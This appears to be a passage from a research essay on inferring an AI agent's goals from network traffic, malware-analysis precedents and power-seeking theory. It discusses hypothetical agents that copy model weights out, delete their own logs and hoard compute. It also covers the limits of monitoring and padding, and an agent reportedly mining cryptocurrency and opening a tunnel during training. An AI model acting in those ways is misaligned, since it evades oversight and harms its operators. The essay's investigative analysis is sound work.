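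Network traffic can also reveal what kind of task a team of agents is working on. Pouryousef and colleagues gave teams of two to five agents ten kinds of task, such as bargaining, fixing bugs or analysing contracts, and recorded the traffic between each agent and its language model. A classifier identified the kind of task correctly about 86% of the time. When it had only one agent's traffic, its accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. The conditions made classification easier, because every agent used the same small model on the researchers' own server and the classifier only had to choose from ten known kinds of task.

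Dangol recorded messages between agents that ran on commercial models from OpenAI and Google, and got a lower figure. An observer who saw only the messages' addresses, sizes and times could identify which of nine kinds of task was under way with 67% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy was already 37% after the first 30% of a task, so an investigator might get some warning before the agents finish.

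The most direct attempt to infer a purpose from traffic concerns research agents, which search the web and write reports. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) exploit the 70 to 140 website visits that such an agent makes for a single question. They gave the language model GPT-4o a list of the sites an agent visited, in order, with times and data sizes, and five examples of other lists with the prompts behind them. GPT-4o then guessed the user's prompt.

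The main reported result, that the attack recovers over 73% of a prompt's function and subject area, is based on an average similarity score, not the share of guesses that were right. Another language model rated the guesses for 20 test prompts from 0 to 1. The guesses averaged 0.77 for having the same general aim as the real prompt, such as comparing or planning, but 0.52 for concerning the same specific things. A single overall rating was lower, at 0.415. For a different agent, whose recorded traffic included advertisements and trackers, the score for general aim was 0.565.

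Even a perfect guess would recover only the agent's assigned goal. If an agent visited a dozen government websites to compare visa rules, GPT-4o would infer a question about visas whether or not the agent was also pursuing something else. The attack also depends on seeing site names, so encrypted DNS with Encrypted Client Hello, or a VPN, would hide much of the evidence it uses.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar traffic

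Researchers were classifying encrypted traffic long before AI agents existed, but recent reviews suggest that many of their best results were illusory, often because of how they divided their data. If they assign connections to the training and test sets at random, the same computers appear in both, and a classifier can succeed by learning which computer ran which application.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, measured how much traffic classifiers' scores depend on the same computers appearing in the training and test sets. On a standard collection of VPN and ordinary traffic, the classifier YaTC had an F1 score of 78.3% with a random split. The score fell to 23.2% when no computer opened connections in both sets. On a collection of malware and harmless traffic, it fell from 99.1% to 75.2%. In a separate experiment with simpler inputs, they gradually increased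 the share of source addresses common to both sets from none to all, which raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points. The gain was only about 8 points when they hid the addresses and other identifiers.

That VPN collection has a more basic flaw, since Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of its sessions weren't encrypted. Classifiers tested on it may therefore owe their success to readable text. The researchers also point to fields that identify a session by accident. For example, the data in each connection is numbered from a random starting point, so the numbers on packets from one session tend to share their leading digits. A classifier that has seen some of a session's packets can then recognise the rest without learning anything about the application.

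Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) similarly find in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* that a newer family of classifiers, modelled on language models, performs poorly without such shortcuts. Software updates can also make a classifier less accurate, even when its training and test data were cleanly separated. *One task to rule them all* (2025) mentions a classifier that did badly on newly collected phone traffic, apparently because the app versions had changed.

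The studies of AI traffic avoid some of these mistakes. Pouryousef and colleagues withheld addresses from their classifiers and tested them on unseen prompts. They also found that the length of the encrypted request alone was enough to identify its category 52% of the time, because some categories had longer prompts, so they switched to using only responses.

Their task classifier still had trouble when the team's organisation changed. In some teams a central planner handed out the work, while in others the agents talked to each other directly. Accuracy was 83% when training and test teams had the same organisation but 52% when they had different ones. Dangol found that task recognition failed completely for combinations of agents absent from the training data. This is a serious problem when investigating an agent with aims of its own, since nobody is likely to have labelled examples of what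 it is doing. Labels learned from the training data are more believable when the agent is doing routine work.

### Padding and other defences

AI companies can make their traffic less informative by adding random data to each chunk, sending several tokens together or inserting dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. Random padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending tokens in groups of five reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and dummy packets from 98.1% to 93.3%. Dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models they tested. The original scores were measured before OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences.

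Combining defences can work much better than using one alone, because size, timing and addresses carry overlapping information. In Dangol's recordings, giving the agents fresh identifiers alone made almost no difference. Making all messages the same size and sending them on a fixed schedule cut accuracy from about six times chance to about four times. Doing both cut it to chance or below. On a live connection, however, the number and order of messages still revealed some information until Dangol added a constant stream of dummy traffic.

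Research agents are harder to disguise because they have to visit websites to do their work. Jeong and colleagues tried adding decoy prompts and steering the agent towards general-purpose sites, which made their attack 29% less effective on average.

Padding would do little to hide a very large upload because it can only add to the volume. An agent moving 40 gigabytes still has to send them somewhere, though it could spread them over many nights or destinations. An investigator can look for this kind of activity in the flow records without a trained classifier.

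### Forty gigabytes a night

Suppose a company's server sends 40 gigabytes to the same outside address every night at 3 a.m., and an AI agent has access to the server. The transfer could be a backup, an ordinary service such as delivering data to a customer, or the agent copying data without permission. The probabilities below are invented to show how much each observation could matter. The investigator starts with a 60% chance of a backup, 39% of an ordinary service and 1% of unauthorised copying by the agent. Each row updates the probabilities from the row above.

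| Observation | Probability if backup | If ordinary service | If unauthorised copying | Chance of copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer is encrypted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| It happens at three every night | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.9% |
| Nobody at the company recognises the destination account | 2% | 5% | 80% | 22% |
| It starts within a minute of a command from the agent | 10% | 30% | 90% | 57% |

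An encrypted transfer to a hosting company at night could be a backup or a theft. Encryption doesn't help tell them apart, because almost everyone uses it. The timing doesn't help either, since companies run backups at night to keep the network free during the day, and a careful thief would choose the same time. The hosting company's name helps little, since backup firms and thieves can rent storage from the same provider.

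Who owns the account matters most. If nobody recognises it, the odds of copying against the innocent explanations combined rise by a factor of about 29. If it is instead the company's own backup account, the chance of copying would fall to about 1 in 1,600, assuming the probability of that finding might be 90% if the traffic is a backup, 30% if it is a service and 5% if it is copying. The investigator can't tell who owns the account from the traffic, so she has to ask the hosting company or look through contracts and bills.

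She needs records from inside the server to establish the timing. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes logs that show which program opened each connection and when it started. She can use them to check whether the agent's process began the transfer or just happened to be running at three. The logs don't cover agents that run inside virtual machines or entirely in the cloud, unless someone collects logs there too.

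The 57% is probably too high, because the last two rows aren't independent. An engineer may have asked the agent to set up backups to a new account and forgotten to tell anyone, which would explain both the unknown account and the agent's command. A short conversation with the engineers could be more informative than another month of traffic data.

The volume of an upload can be a clue if it matches the size of something valuable. A language model with 20 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 40 gigabytes. But a thief needs to copy an unchanging file only once, so a transfer that repeats every night better fits a backup or the theft of something that changes daily. Traffic inside the company may help distinguish these explanations. If, just before each upload, the server fetches 40 gigabytes from the machine that stores the model's weights, it is probably uploading the weights.

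Even then she wouldn't know why the agent was sending them. It might be trying to preserve a copy of the model, obeying an instruction an attacker had hidden in a web page, or saving its work elsewhere because the usual disk was full. Any of these could leave the same flow record, which shows whom the system is communicating with and how much it sends, but seldom why.

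## How malware analysts establish what a program is for

Malware analysts regularly have to work out why a program does what it does, usually after its author has tried to stop them. Their big advantage over an investigator with only flow records is that they have a copy of the program, which they can take apart and run as often as they like. Even so, they took about five months to establish a program's purpose in one famous case and years in another. In a third, they seem not to have worked out what part of the program was for.

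### Reading the code and running it

Analysts usually begin with static analysis, which means examining a file without running it. They search it for readable text, such as web addresses, and list the operating-system functions it can call. A disassembler turns the machine code back into instructions that a person can follow. In principle these instructions cover everything the program could do, but malware authors often encrypt parts of the file, so there is little to read until the program runs.

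Dynamic analysis means running the program on an isolated machine and watching it. Monitoring software records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or connecting to a network. The analyst also compares the disk before and after the run to see what changed. The machine can't safely contact the attacker's real server, so the analyst may set up a fake one to respond instead.

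AI agents can now do this work. In Rogue Authority's *One VHDX kit, five lures* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used static tools and an isolated environment with a fake server to analyse five versions of a phishing kit. The victim opens what looks like a PDF and sees a well-written document, while a small program fetches a command from a server and runs it in the background. The program worked the same way in all five versions, and even a complete reading of it shows only that it runs whatever the server sends. The bait documents reveal more about the kit's purpose. Two versions used documents about euro policy and three used Moldovan government documents, so the attackers were probably targeting people who deal with those subjects.

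Analysts often then look up the recorded behaviour in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK sorts techniques by tactic, the immediate aim a technique serves. Tactics are instrumental goals, and attackers with very different final goals share them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017), for example, puts encrypting or scrambling code under the tactic "Stealth". Its examples include a 2016 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply and a compromise of software from the phone-system company 3CX. Both groups of attackers wanted to avoid notice, but knowing this wouldn't help an analyst guess that one of them was targeting a power grid.

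### One run follows one path

Programs are full of branches, where the code does one thing if a condition holds and something else if it doesn't. A single run takes one side of each branch it reaches, so it shows what the program does in one set of circumstances. If the payload (the part that does the damage) runs only under a condition that the isolated machine doesn't meet, the analyst may record a harmless run.

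Sometimes analysts can easily meet the condition once they have found it. Joe Security, which sells systems for testing malware, describes a program that ran only on computers joined to a Windows domain, as office computers usually are. It ran when the analysts gave it a virtual machine joined to a domain. Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* (2025) describes a fake version of GitHub's desktop software whose payload stays encrypted on machines without a GPU, including many analysis machines.

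A program's purpose is harder to establish when the condition for running it is secret. Symantec's *Swallowtail* (2026) reports that a Russian espionage group broke into a naval shipbuilder and used a program with an encrypted payload. The attackers supply the key only when they start the program, so an analyst who has the file but not the key can't run the payload.

Analysts can also explore paths that a program didn't take. They can save its state at a branch, reverse the result of the check and let it continue. In another method, called symbolic execution, they leave the input undetermined and use a solver to calculate which values would lead to a particular piece of code. Both methods quickly become computationally demanding, since 30 independent yes-or-no checks allow more than a billion paths. Reversing a check may also force the program down a path it could never take by itself, and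 such a path isn't evidence of what the program is for.

### What the undecidability theorems rule out

Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can get around this problem for every program. The most general result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. For any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

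The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Suppose there were a perfect detector of programs that send out passwords. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and sends out passwords once P has finished. The new program sends passwords only if P finishes, so the detector would also reveal whether P finishes. That would contradict Turing's result, so the perfect detector can't exist.

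In the 1980s Fred Cohen gave a more direct argument that no checker can always correctly determine whether a program spreads like a virus. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and spreads if and only if the checker classifies it as not spreading. The checker would be wrong about this program whichever way it classified it.

These theorems rule out a method that is always right about every program. An analyst can still establish what a particular program does, and checkers are still possible if they sometimes answer "don't know" or raise false alarms. For example, a checker that rejected every program able to modify other programs would stop viruses that do this, but it would also block many legitimate installers. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. Real computers have a limited number of possible states, which could in principle all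 be checked, but even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

An investigator interested in goals has a more basic reason not to make too much of undecidability, which is that a program's purpose isn't a property of what it computes. A company's IT department and a thief can use identical copies of a remote-control program, and a perfect detector of behaviour would give the same answer for both. The analysts in the three cases below were held up because they lacked a decryption key or knowledge about the world outside the program, not because of Rice's or Cohen's results.

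### Stuxnet

The security firm VirusBlokAda reported a new worm, now called Stuxnet, on 17 June 2010. By early August Symantec had found that it could change the code on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, and hide the changes from the operators. This looked like sabotage, but Symantec needed three more months to narrow down the target.

How widely Stuxnet spread was a poor guide to its purpose. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) reports about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. But Stuxnet's working attack altered a controller only if it was a particular Siemens model, had a particular communications card, and was connected to at least 33 devices with either of two identification numbers.

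Symantec asked the public for help with the part it couldn't interpret, and heard from a Dutch specialist in Profibus, the network standard that these controllers used. In November Symantec announced that the devices were frequency converter drives, which control the speed of motors, made by one company based in Finland and another in Tehran. The drives also had to be running between 807 and 1210 Hz, much faster than most motors need. Symantec's analysts were fairly confident that the target wasn't a conveyor belt in a packaging plant, but they said they weren't experts in industrial control and asked readers what else ran at such speeds.

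Even an analyst with the right equipment could have missed the attack by watching for only a week, because in that time Stuxnet would have spread but done nothing to the machinery. It first counts 1,111,968 readings from the drives, at up to 60 a minute, which takes nearly 13 days. It then waits another two hours before briefly raising the motors' maximum frequency to 1410 Hz. After about 27 more days, it lowers the frequency to 2 Hz and then raises it to 1064 Hz.

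Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, considered whether the motors Stuxnet targeted were driving Iran's uranium centrifuges. They reported that, according to knowledgeable officials, the normal speed of Iran's main centrifuge was 1064 Hz, though one official said that Iran often ran it at 1002 Hz. Stuxnet's sequence of speeds also looked suitable for breaking a centrifuge. But they called the evidence "not yet sufficient", because the same kind of drive has other uses, such as powering vacuum pumps, and they didn't know whether the Tehran manufacturer supplied the enrichment programme.

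The match with 1064 Hz is strong evidence, but its strength is easy to overstate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that code aimed at the centrifuges had a 50% chance of using either 1064 or 1002 Hz. If the code had another target and every whole number from 807 to 1210 was equally likely, the chance of using one of those two speeds would be 2 in 404, or about 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is then about 100. Counting only 1064 as a match in the second calculation would double the ratio, but that would be a mistake, since 1002 would have seemed just as convincing. If some vacuum pump also normally ran at 1064 Hz, the match wouldn't help distinguish it from a centrifuge.

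Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the computers it had passed through. By February 2011 Symantec had used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. The worm also contained a second, unfinished attack on another model of controller. This attack was written for six groups of 164 devices, which Symantec suggested could be centrifuges. It was disabled because a block of data was missing. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues later analysed an older version of the worm that does build this block.

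### Fast16

Fast16 is a sabotage program from the same period. The compilation date in its main file is 30 August 2005. Somebody uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, where hardly any antivirus program flagged it. HackingPassion dates the upload to October 2016, and Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* dates it to October 2017. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne found the file there in 2019. According to Zero Day, he and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, failed for years to work out what it did, then tried using AI and succeeded.

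SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (April 2026) describes a file that looked like a routine Windows service but contained a driver that rewrites other programs as the computer loads them. The driver has 101 rules, each specifying a pattern of machine code to look for and what to do on finding it. Most of the code it inserts only redirects the program, but one larger block multiplies numbers by scaling factors, which falsifies a calculation.

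To find out which program's calculations Fast16 was meant to corrupt, SentinelOne's researchers turned the rules into search patterns and ran them on a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and these were specialised programs for precise calculations in engineering and physics. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates events such as car crashes, PKPM, which is used in structural engineering, and MOHID, which models water. The researchers could tell that Fast16 corrupted high-precision calculations, but not which ones.

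Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* goes through the inserted code step by step. The code waits until the simulation has progressed far enough, then leaves some results alone and reduces others according to a fixed formula. The independent analyst who wrote the analysis could reproduce the formula but not identify the physical quantity being reduced, and doubted that anyone ever would. He guessed that Fast16 made some material look stronger than it was.

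Within weeks, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified the program's purpose. Symantec's analysts matched the rules to particular versions of LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, then translated the unexplained numbers into those programs' settings. The malware falsifies results only in full-scale simulations of high-explosive detonations, and only under conditions that fit a simulated nuclear weapon. A car crash simulated in the same software would produce correct results. Symantec thanked specialists in nuclear proliferation for their help. Reversemode had much of the same code to work from, so Symantec's advantage was knowing what the numbers referred to outside the code.

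The rules also suggest how the victims behaved. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation software, and the developers seem to have added support for one older version after a newer one. Symantec's explanation is that the engineers noticed strange results and went back to an earlier version, so the attackers added support for that version too. Symantec treats this as anecdotal evidence. If the explanation is right, the attackers adapted to keep producing the same result after the engineers changed versions, which is hard to explain as an accident.

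Some questions about the program's purpose are still open. David Albright, the physicist who examined Stuxnet's target in 2010, told Zero Day that the evidence pointed to Iran's weapons programme, but that he couldn't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He thinks the false results were meant to persuade engineers that good designs had failed. Symantec is less definite and says it is unclear how the users reacted, since an expert might have noticed that the altered numbers were inconsistent with the rest.

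### Gauss

Gauss, which Kaspersky discovered in 2012, shows how an author can make the trigger condition unreadable. Kaspersky (2012) recorded more than 2,500 infections, mostly in the Middle East. According to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Looks for Help Deciphering Gauss Malware*, the readable parts stole browser histories, passwords and financial information, including from customers of several Lebanese banks. Gauss also spread an encrypted payload on USB sticks, and the key to that payload isn't anywhere in the program. From the readable parts alone, an analyst might reasonably have concluded that Gauss was for spying on bank accounts.

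Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how Gauss makes the key from the computer it is on:

1. It lists the folders in which Windows looks for programs, and adds certain folders from the directory where programs are installed.
2. It pairs up the names on this list, adds some fixed data to each pair, and puts the result through a hash function 10,000 times. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and working back from the fingerprint to the text is impractical.
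3. It compares the final fingerprint with one stored in the program. If they differ for every pair, it stops.
4. If they match, it hashes the same pair with different fixed data to make the key, then decrypts the payload and runs it.

Stuxnet's check contained the drives' identification numbers, which a specialist could recognise, whereas Gauss's check contains only a fingerprint. An analyst can use the fingerprint to confirm a correct guess but not to work out what to guess. The only clue is that a folder from the installation directory counts only if its name begins with a character that the computer sorts after "z", such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the symbol "~".

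Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success. The blog Cryptography Engineering predicted that somebody would eventually break the encryption by searching through file names on fast graphics processors, since 10,000 rounds of hashing is relatively few. Such a search is feasible if the right name is on the analyst's list. A billion candidate pairs need about 10^13 hashes, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes. But if the name has ten unknown characters from an alphabet of 100, there are 10^20 possibilities, and at 10^11 hashes a second the search would take more than 300,000 years. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, the security researcher Boldizsár Bencsáth said he did not expect anyone to succeed without more information from victims.

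As of late 2026 there seems to be no public report of anyone decrypting the payload. Someone may still have done it, since an intelligence agency that succeeded would have little reason to say so. The payload's size is very weak evidence of its purpose, though Kaspersky noted that it was big enough to hold an attack like Stuxnet's on industrial systems.

Quarkslab notes that researchers had been proposing ways to lock a payload to its target since 1998, and that these methods also make an attack more precise. So the encryption alone doesn't show whether Gauss's developers cared more about secrecy or about not hitting the wrong computer.

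### From malware to AI systems

An AI system is harder to read than any of these programs. The people who wrote Stuxnet and Fast16 knew their targets and had to write them into the code in some form. A neural network's weights contain no list of drives or rules for an analyst to look up. Researchers can now read some of a large model's internal states, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2, but they are still far from being able to list its trigger conditions as Symantec did for Stuxnet.

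There may also be no single purpose to find. A language model can repair software for one customer and break into a network for another without any change to its weights. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports on ClosedQuorum, a Windows program that uses several language models to choose its next attack action. Cisco Talos researchers identified the program but have not confirmed that anyone has used it in a real attack. Much of the evidence about such a program's assigned goal is likely to be in the ordinary code and written instructions around the models, which an analyst can read in the usual way. But the code and instructions may not determine which action the models will choose on a given machine, and they would not reveal a goal that a model had acquired in training.

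Like malware, an AI model can have trigger conditions. Developers can train it, deliberately or not, to behave differently when a certain phrase appears or when it has access to certain tools. The main obstacle to finding these conditions is the number of possible prompts, rather than Rice's theorem. A model that answers a prompt of limited length always finishes, and the number of such prompts is finite, so analysts could in principle test them all. But a 20-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 possible forms, which is too many to try. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

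Isolated testing has the same limits for AI models, and they are probably worse. The program that Joe Security tested had one check, which the analysts could find in its code and satisfy. A model can recognise a test from any number of small cues, and no line of code shows which cue mattered. Just as a short test could miss what Stuxnet did after its 13-day wait, an agent that behaves well for an afternoon in a sandbox may not have met the situation in which it would behave differently, such as its first unexplained loss of access or its thousandth task.

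Selectivity seems to be the most useful evidence for inferring goals. A system is selective to the extent that it affects only some of the things it could have affected. This was the best clue to purpose in both cases that analysts solved. Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers, but its attack would work at very few industrial sites. Fast16 had access to every calculation in LS-DYNA but corrupted only one kind. Each extra condition on when an attack runs takes effort to write and reduces the number of machines the attack will work on, so an author has little reason to include it unless the purpose requires it.

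An investigator can look for the same thing in an AI agent without reading its weights. Suppose an agent can delete any of 4,000 log files, 40 of which record its own commands. It deletes 12 files, all from those 40. The probability of this happening by random choice is below 1 in 10^24. The investigator can rule out random deletion, but not every innocent explanation, because an instruction to tidy up its own files could lead the agent to the same selection as an attempt to hide something. She would learn more from files for which the two explanations predict different choices, such as logs that record the agent's commands but belong to another program.

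Selectivity is weaker evidence of purpose in a model than in malware, because a model can be selective without anyone having decided that it should be. Training can leave a model with odd preferences that serve no purpose. The environment may also account for some of the selection, if the agent had permission to delete only certain files or some targets were too difficult to attack. Mythos 5, for example, mostly left outside targets alone because of practical obstacles. Before counting an untouched target as evidence about a goal, an investigator has to check that the system had information about it and could reach it.

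## Interpreting the acquisition of resources

Stuxnet's choice of target revealed much about its purpose because few other purposes would have required targeting those particular drives at those speeds. Money, computing power and passwords can be used for almost anything, so an investigator who finds that an agent has been collecting them learns little about its goals, though she may still have good reason to switch it off.

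### Why different goals call for the same things

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a robot built to play chess. Even if nobody gave it a wish to survive or to own anything, it has a reason to resist being turned off, because it would then play no more games, and a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would help it play.

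The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is convergent if achieving it would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

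If Bostrom is right that resources are useful for a wide range of final goals, an observer can predict, without knowing an agent's final goal, that it will acquire resources. But for the same reason, the observer can't infer the goal from the resources the agent acquires. The more goals a resource serves, the less the observer learns about the agent's goal from seeing the agent acquire it.

### The power-seeking theorem

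Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of this argument into mathematics. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and follows an optimal policy for its reward function. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

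power of state s = (1 − γ) / γ × average of (best achievable total reward from s − reward at s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step. The formula subtracts the reward at s because the agent is already there and can't influence that reward.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

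The main theorem is about where optimal agents end up in the long run. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, a larger set D and a smaller set D′, under these conditions:

- The agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time.
- D contains a copy of D′, which means that swapping the labels of some states turns every outcome in D′ into one in D.
- Any other outcomes worth pursuing share no states with those in D or D′.

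Then for most reward functions, it is optimal to end up in D rather than D′. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour D as favour D′. Strictly more favour D if it also includes a worthwhile outcome with no counterpart in D′.

For example, suppose a software agent can let itself be shut down or keep running and settle into one of two other states. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, so the agent does best to keep running in the other four. If there were 999 alternatives to shutdown and every state had a different reward, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 arrangements. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, in which dying leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive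 leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open.

Counting arrangements this way gives them all equal weight, which poorly describes how real systems get their goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem also concerns keeping options open, which is broader than hoarding money or processors. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

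Real agents aren't optimal either, but this may matter less. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to any decision procedure that can be redirected from one outcome to the others by changing its settings. In one of its examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure picks option A for a 1 and option B for anything else. This procedure has no goal, yet five of its six settings lead to B. The result doesn't cover a procedure that picks A at every setting. Whether a trained language model behaves more like the first procedure or the second is an empirical question.

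### Useful to have, costly to get

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would be useful for it to have. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because it takes time and they might fail. An agent whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

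Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, these desires are equally likely to favour either act, whatever the acts are. An obvious reply is that a single choice is a poor test, because resources are useful for what they make possible later.

Gallow does find some convergence in sequences of choices. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of five days and can take only one. If it is equally likely to prefer any of them, it takes the first prize 20% of the time and waits 80% of the time. This is a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's current desires. None of these is a general bias towards survival or resources. For example, the bias towards later choices favours playing a round of Russian roulette over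 a safe option if surviving the round leads to another choice and the safe option ends the game.

The disagreement is partly about what goals can include. Gallow allows an agent to care about how it gets a result as well as the result itself. An agent calculating the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to acquire more computers, even if doing so would give it more digits in the end. Much of the formal work, including work by Turner and colleagues, leaves out such preferences.

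*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. It defines the power a position gives an agent as the agent's control over the probabilities of different final outcomes. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the first position extends the agent's control in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even run some risk to get it. But most real options close off some possibilities while opening others.

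Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one outcome should rule that outcome out, because this guarantees it an acceptable result, while the other option gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting what it wants instead of 1/3.

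This result makes an agent's choices harder to forecast, but it helps an investigator, because a choice that isn't determined by power can reveal something about the agent's goal.

According to Tarsney, convergence is a better guide to agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. Where many agents compete and seeking power is risky, convergence may predict little. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Showing that power would help an agent doesn't show that the agent would accept humanity's disempowerment to get it.

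If the critics are right that few goals make gathering resources worthwhile, then acquisition is stronger evidence about an agent's goals when it does happen, because the agent probably has one of those few. An investigator therefore needs to estimate how likely the agent would be to gather those resources under each goal she suspects.

### What acquisition is worth as evidence

Suppose an agent has rented extra processors that nobody asked for. The investigator considers two open-ended goals, making as much money as possible and proving as many theorems as possible. Her third hypothesis is a bounded task, finishing a report that a user requested. She estimates that the agent would rent the processors 90% of the time if it wanted money, 85% if it wanted theorems and 5% if it only wanted to finish the report. The likelihood ratios from these invented numbers are:

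- money against report: 90 / 5 = 18
- theorems against report: 85 / 5 = 17
- money against theorems: 90 / 85 = about 1.06

If she began by giving each open-ended goal a 2% chance and the report 96%, the probability that the agent has one of the open-ended goals rises from 4% to about 42%. That increase might be large enough to justify cutting off the agent's access. But she now gives money 22% and theorems 20%, so if the agent does have an open-ended goal, she still has almost no idea which one.

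Seeing more acquisitions barely helps. Even if they were all independent, she would need about 40 of them for the evidence to favour money-seeking over theorem-proving by 10 to 1. Restraint would be slightly more informative. A money-seeker would leave the processors alone 10% of the time and a theorem-prover 15%, so seeing the system leave them alone once would favour theorem-proving by 1.5 to 1.

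The 5% estimate is the most worrying because it assumes that the report doesn't require extra processors. If the deadline is tight and its own machine is too slow, an agent that cares only about the report might rent extra processors half the time, and the ratio would fall from 18 to 1.8.

### Kind, amount, timing and spending

The investigator can learn more from the kind of resource the agent took. Cloud credit is useful whether the agent wants to make money or prove theorems, but a subscription to live share prices is much easier to explain if the agent wants money.

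The amount of resources an agent acquires helps separate bounded goals from open-ended ones. If a task needs 500 credits' worth of computing, taking 500 suggests a bounded goal, while taking 50,000 suggests an open-ended one. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent with a bounded goal might take extra as a safety margin, and one with an open-ended goal might take little to avoid attention.

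The timing of an acquisition can also help show its purpose. An agent that only wants to finish its report has no use for new processors after handing it in. If the agent keeps renting them, the investigator should check whether the script that releases them is faulty before concluding that it wants them for something else. She should also look at what the agent gave up to get resources. Free credits are useful for almost any goal, so taking them is weak evidence for any particular one, but an agent that abandons the report to get them probably wanted them for another purpose.

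How an agent spends its resources is usually the best evidence of its goals, because it has to give up something general-purpose to get something more specific. Suppose the rented processors search for proofs for a month, and the agent makes no attempt to sell the results. If a theorem-prover would do this with 70% probability and a money-seeker with 2%, the observation favors the theorem-prover by 35 to 1, and it distinguishes the two goals better than 40 acquisitions would.

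An agent may use one general-purpose resource to acquire another. For example, it might rent processors and use them to earn more money. The investigator then has to keep tracing its spending until it buys something that an agent with a rival goal wouldn't need. Waiting for that purchase can be unsafe, because an agent that accumulates resources first and spends them later may not produce the most useful evidence until it is already hard to stop.

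### Why did ROME mine cryptocurrency?

Alibaba's coding agent ROME took computing power, and perhaps money, but nobody has published what it did with the proceeds. The firewall alerts and training logs showed that ROME itself started the mining and opened the tunnel, but not why it did so.

According to *Let It Flow*, the violations recurred across several training runs, and the team first learned of them from the firewall, not from its training measurements. The mining ran on GPUs meant for training, which raised the team's costs. Telemetry might have revealed that the GPUs weren't training, but it wouldn't have shown who had started the mining.

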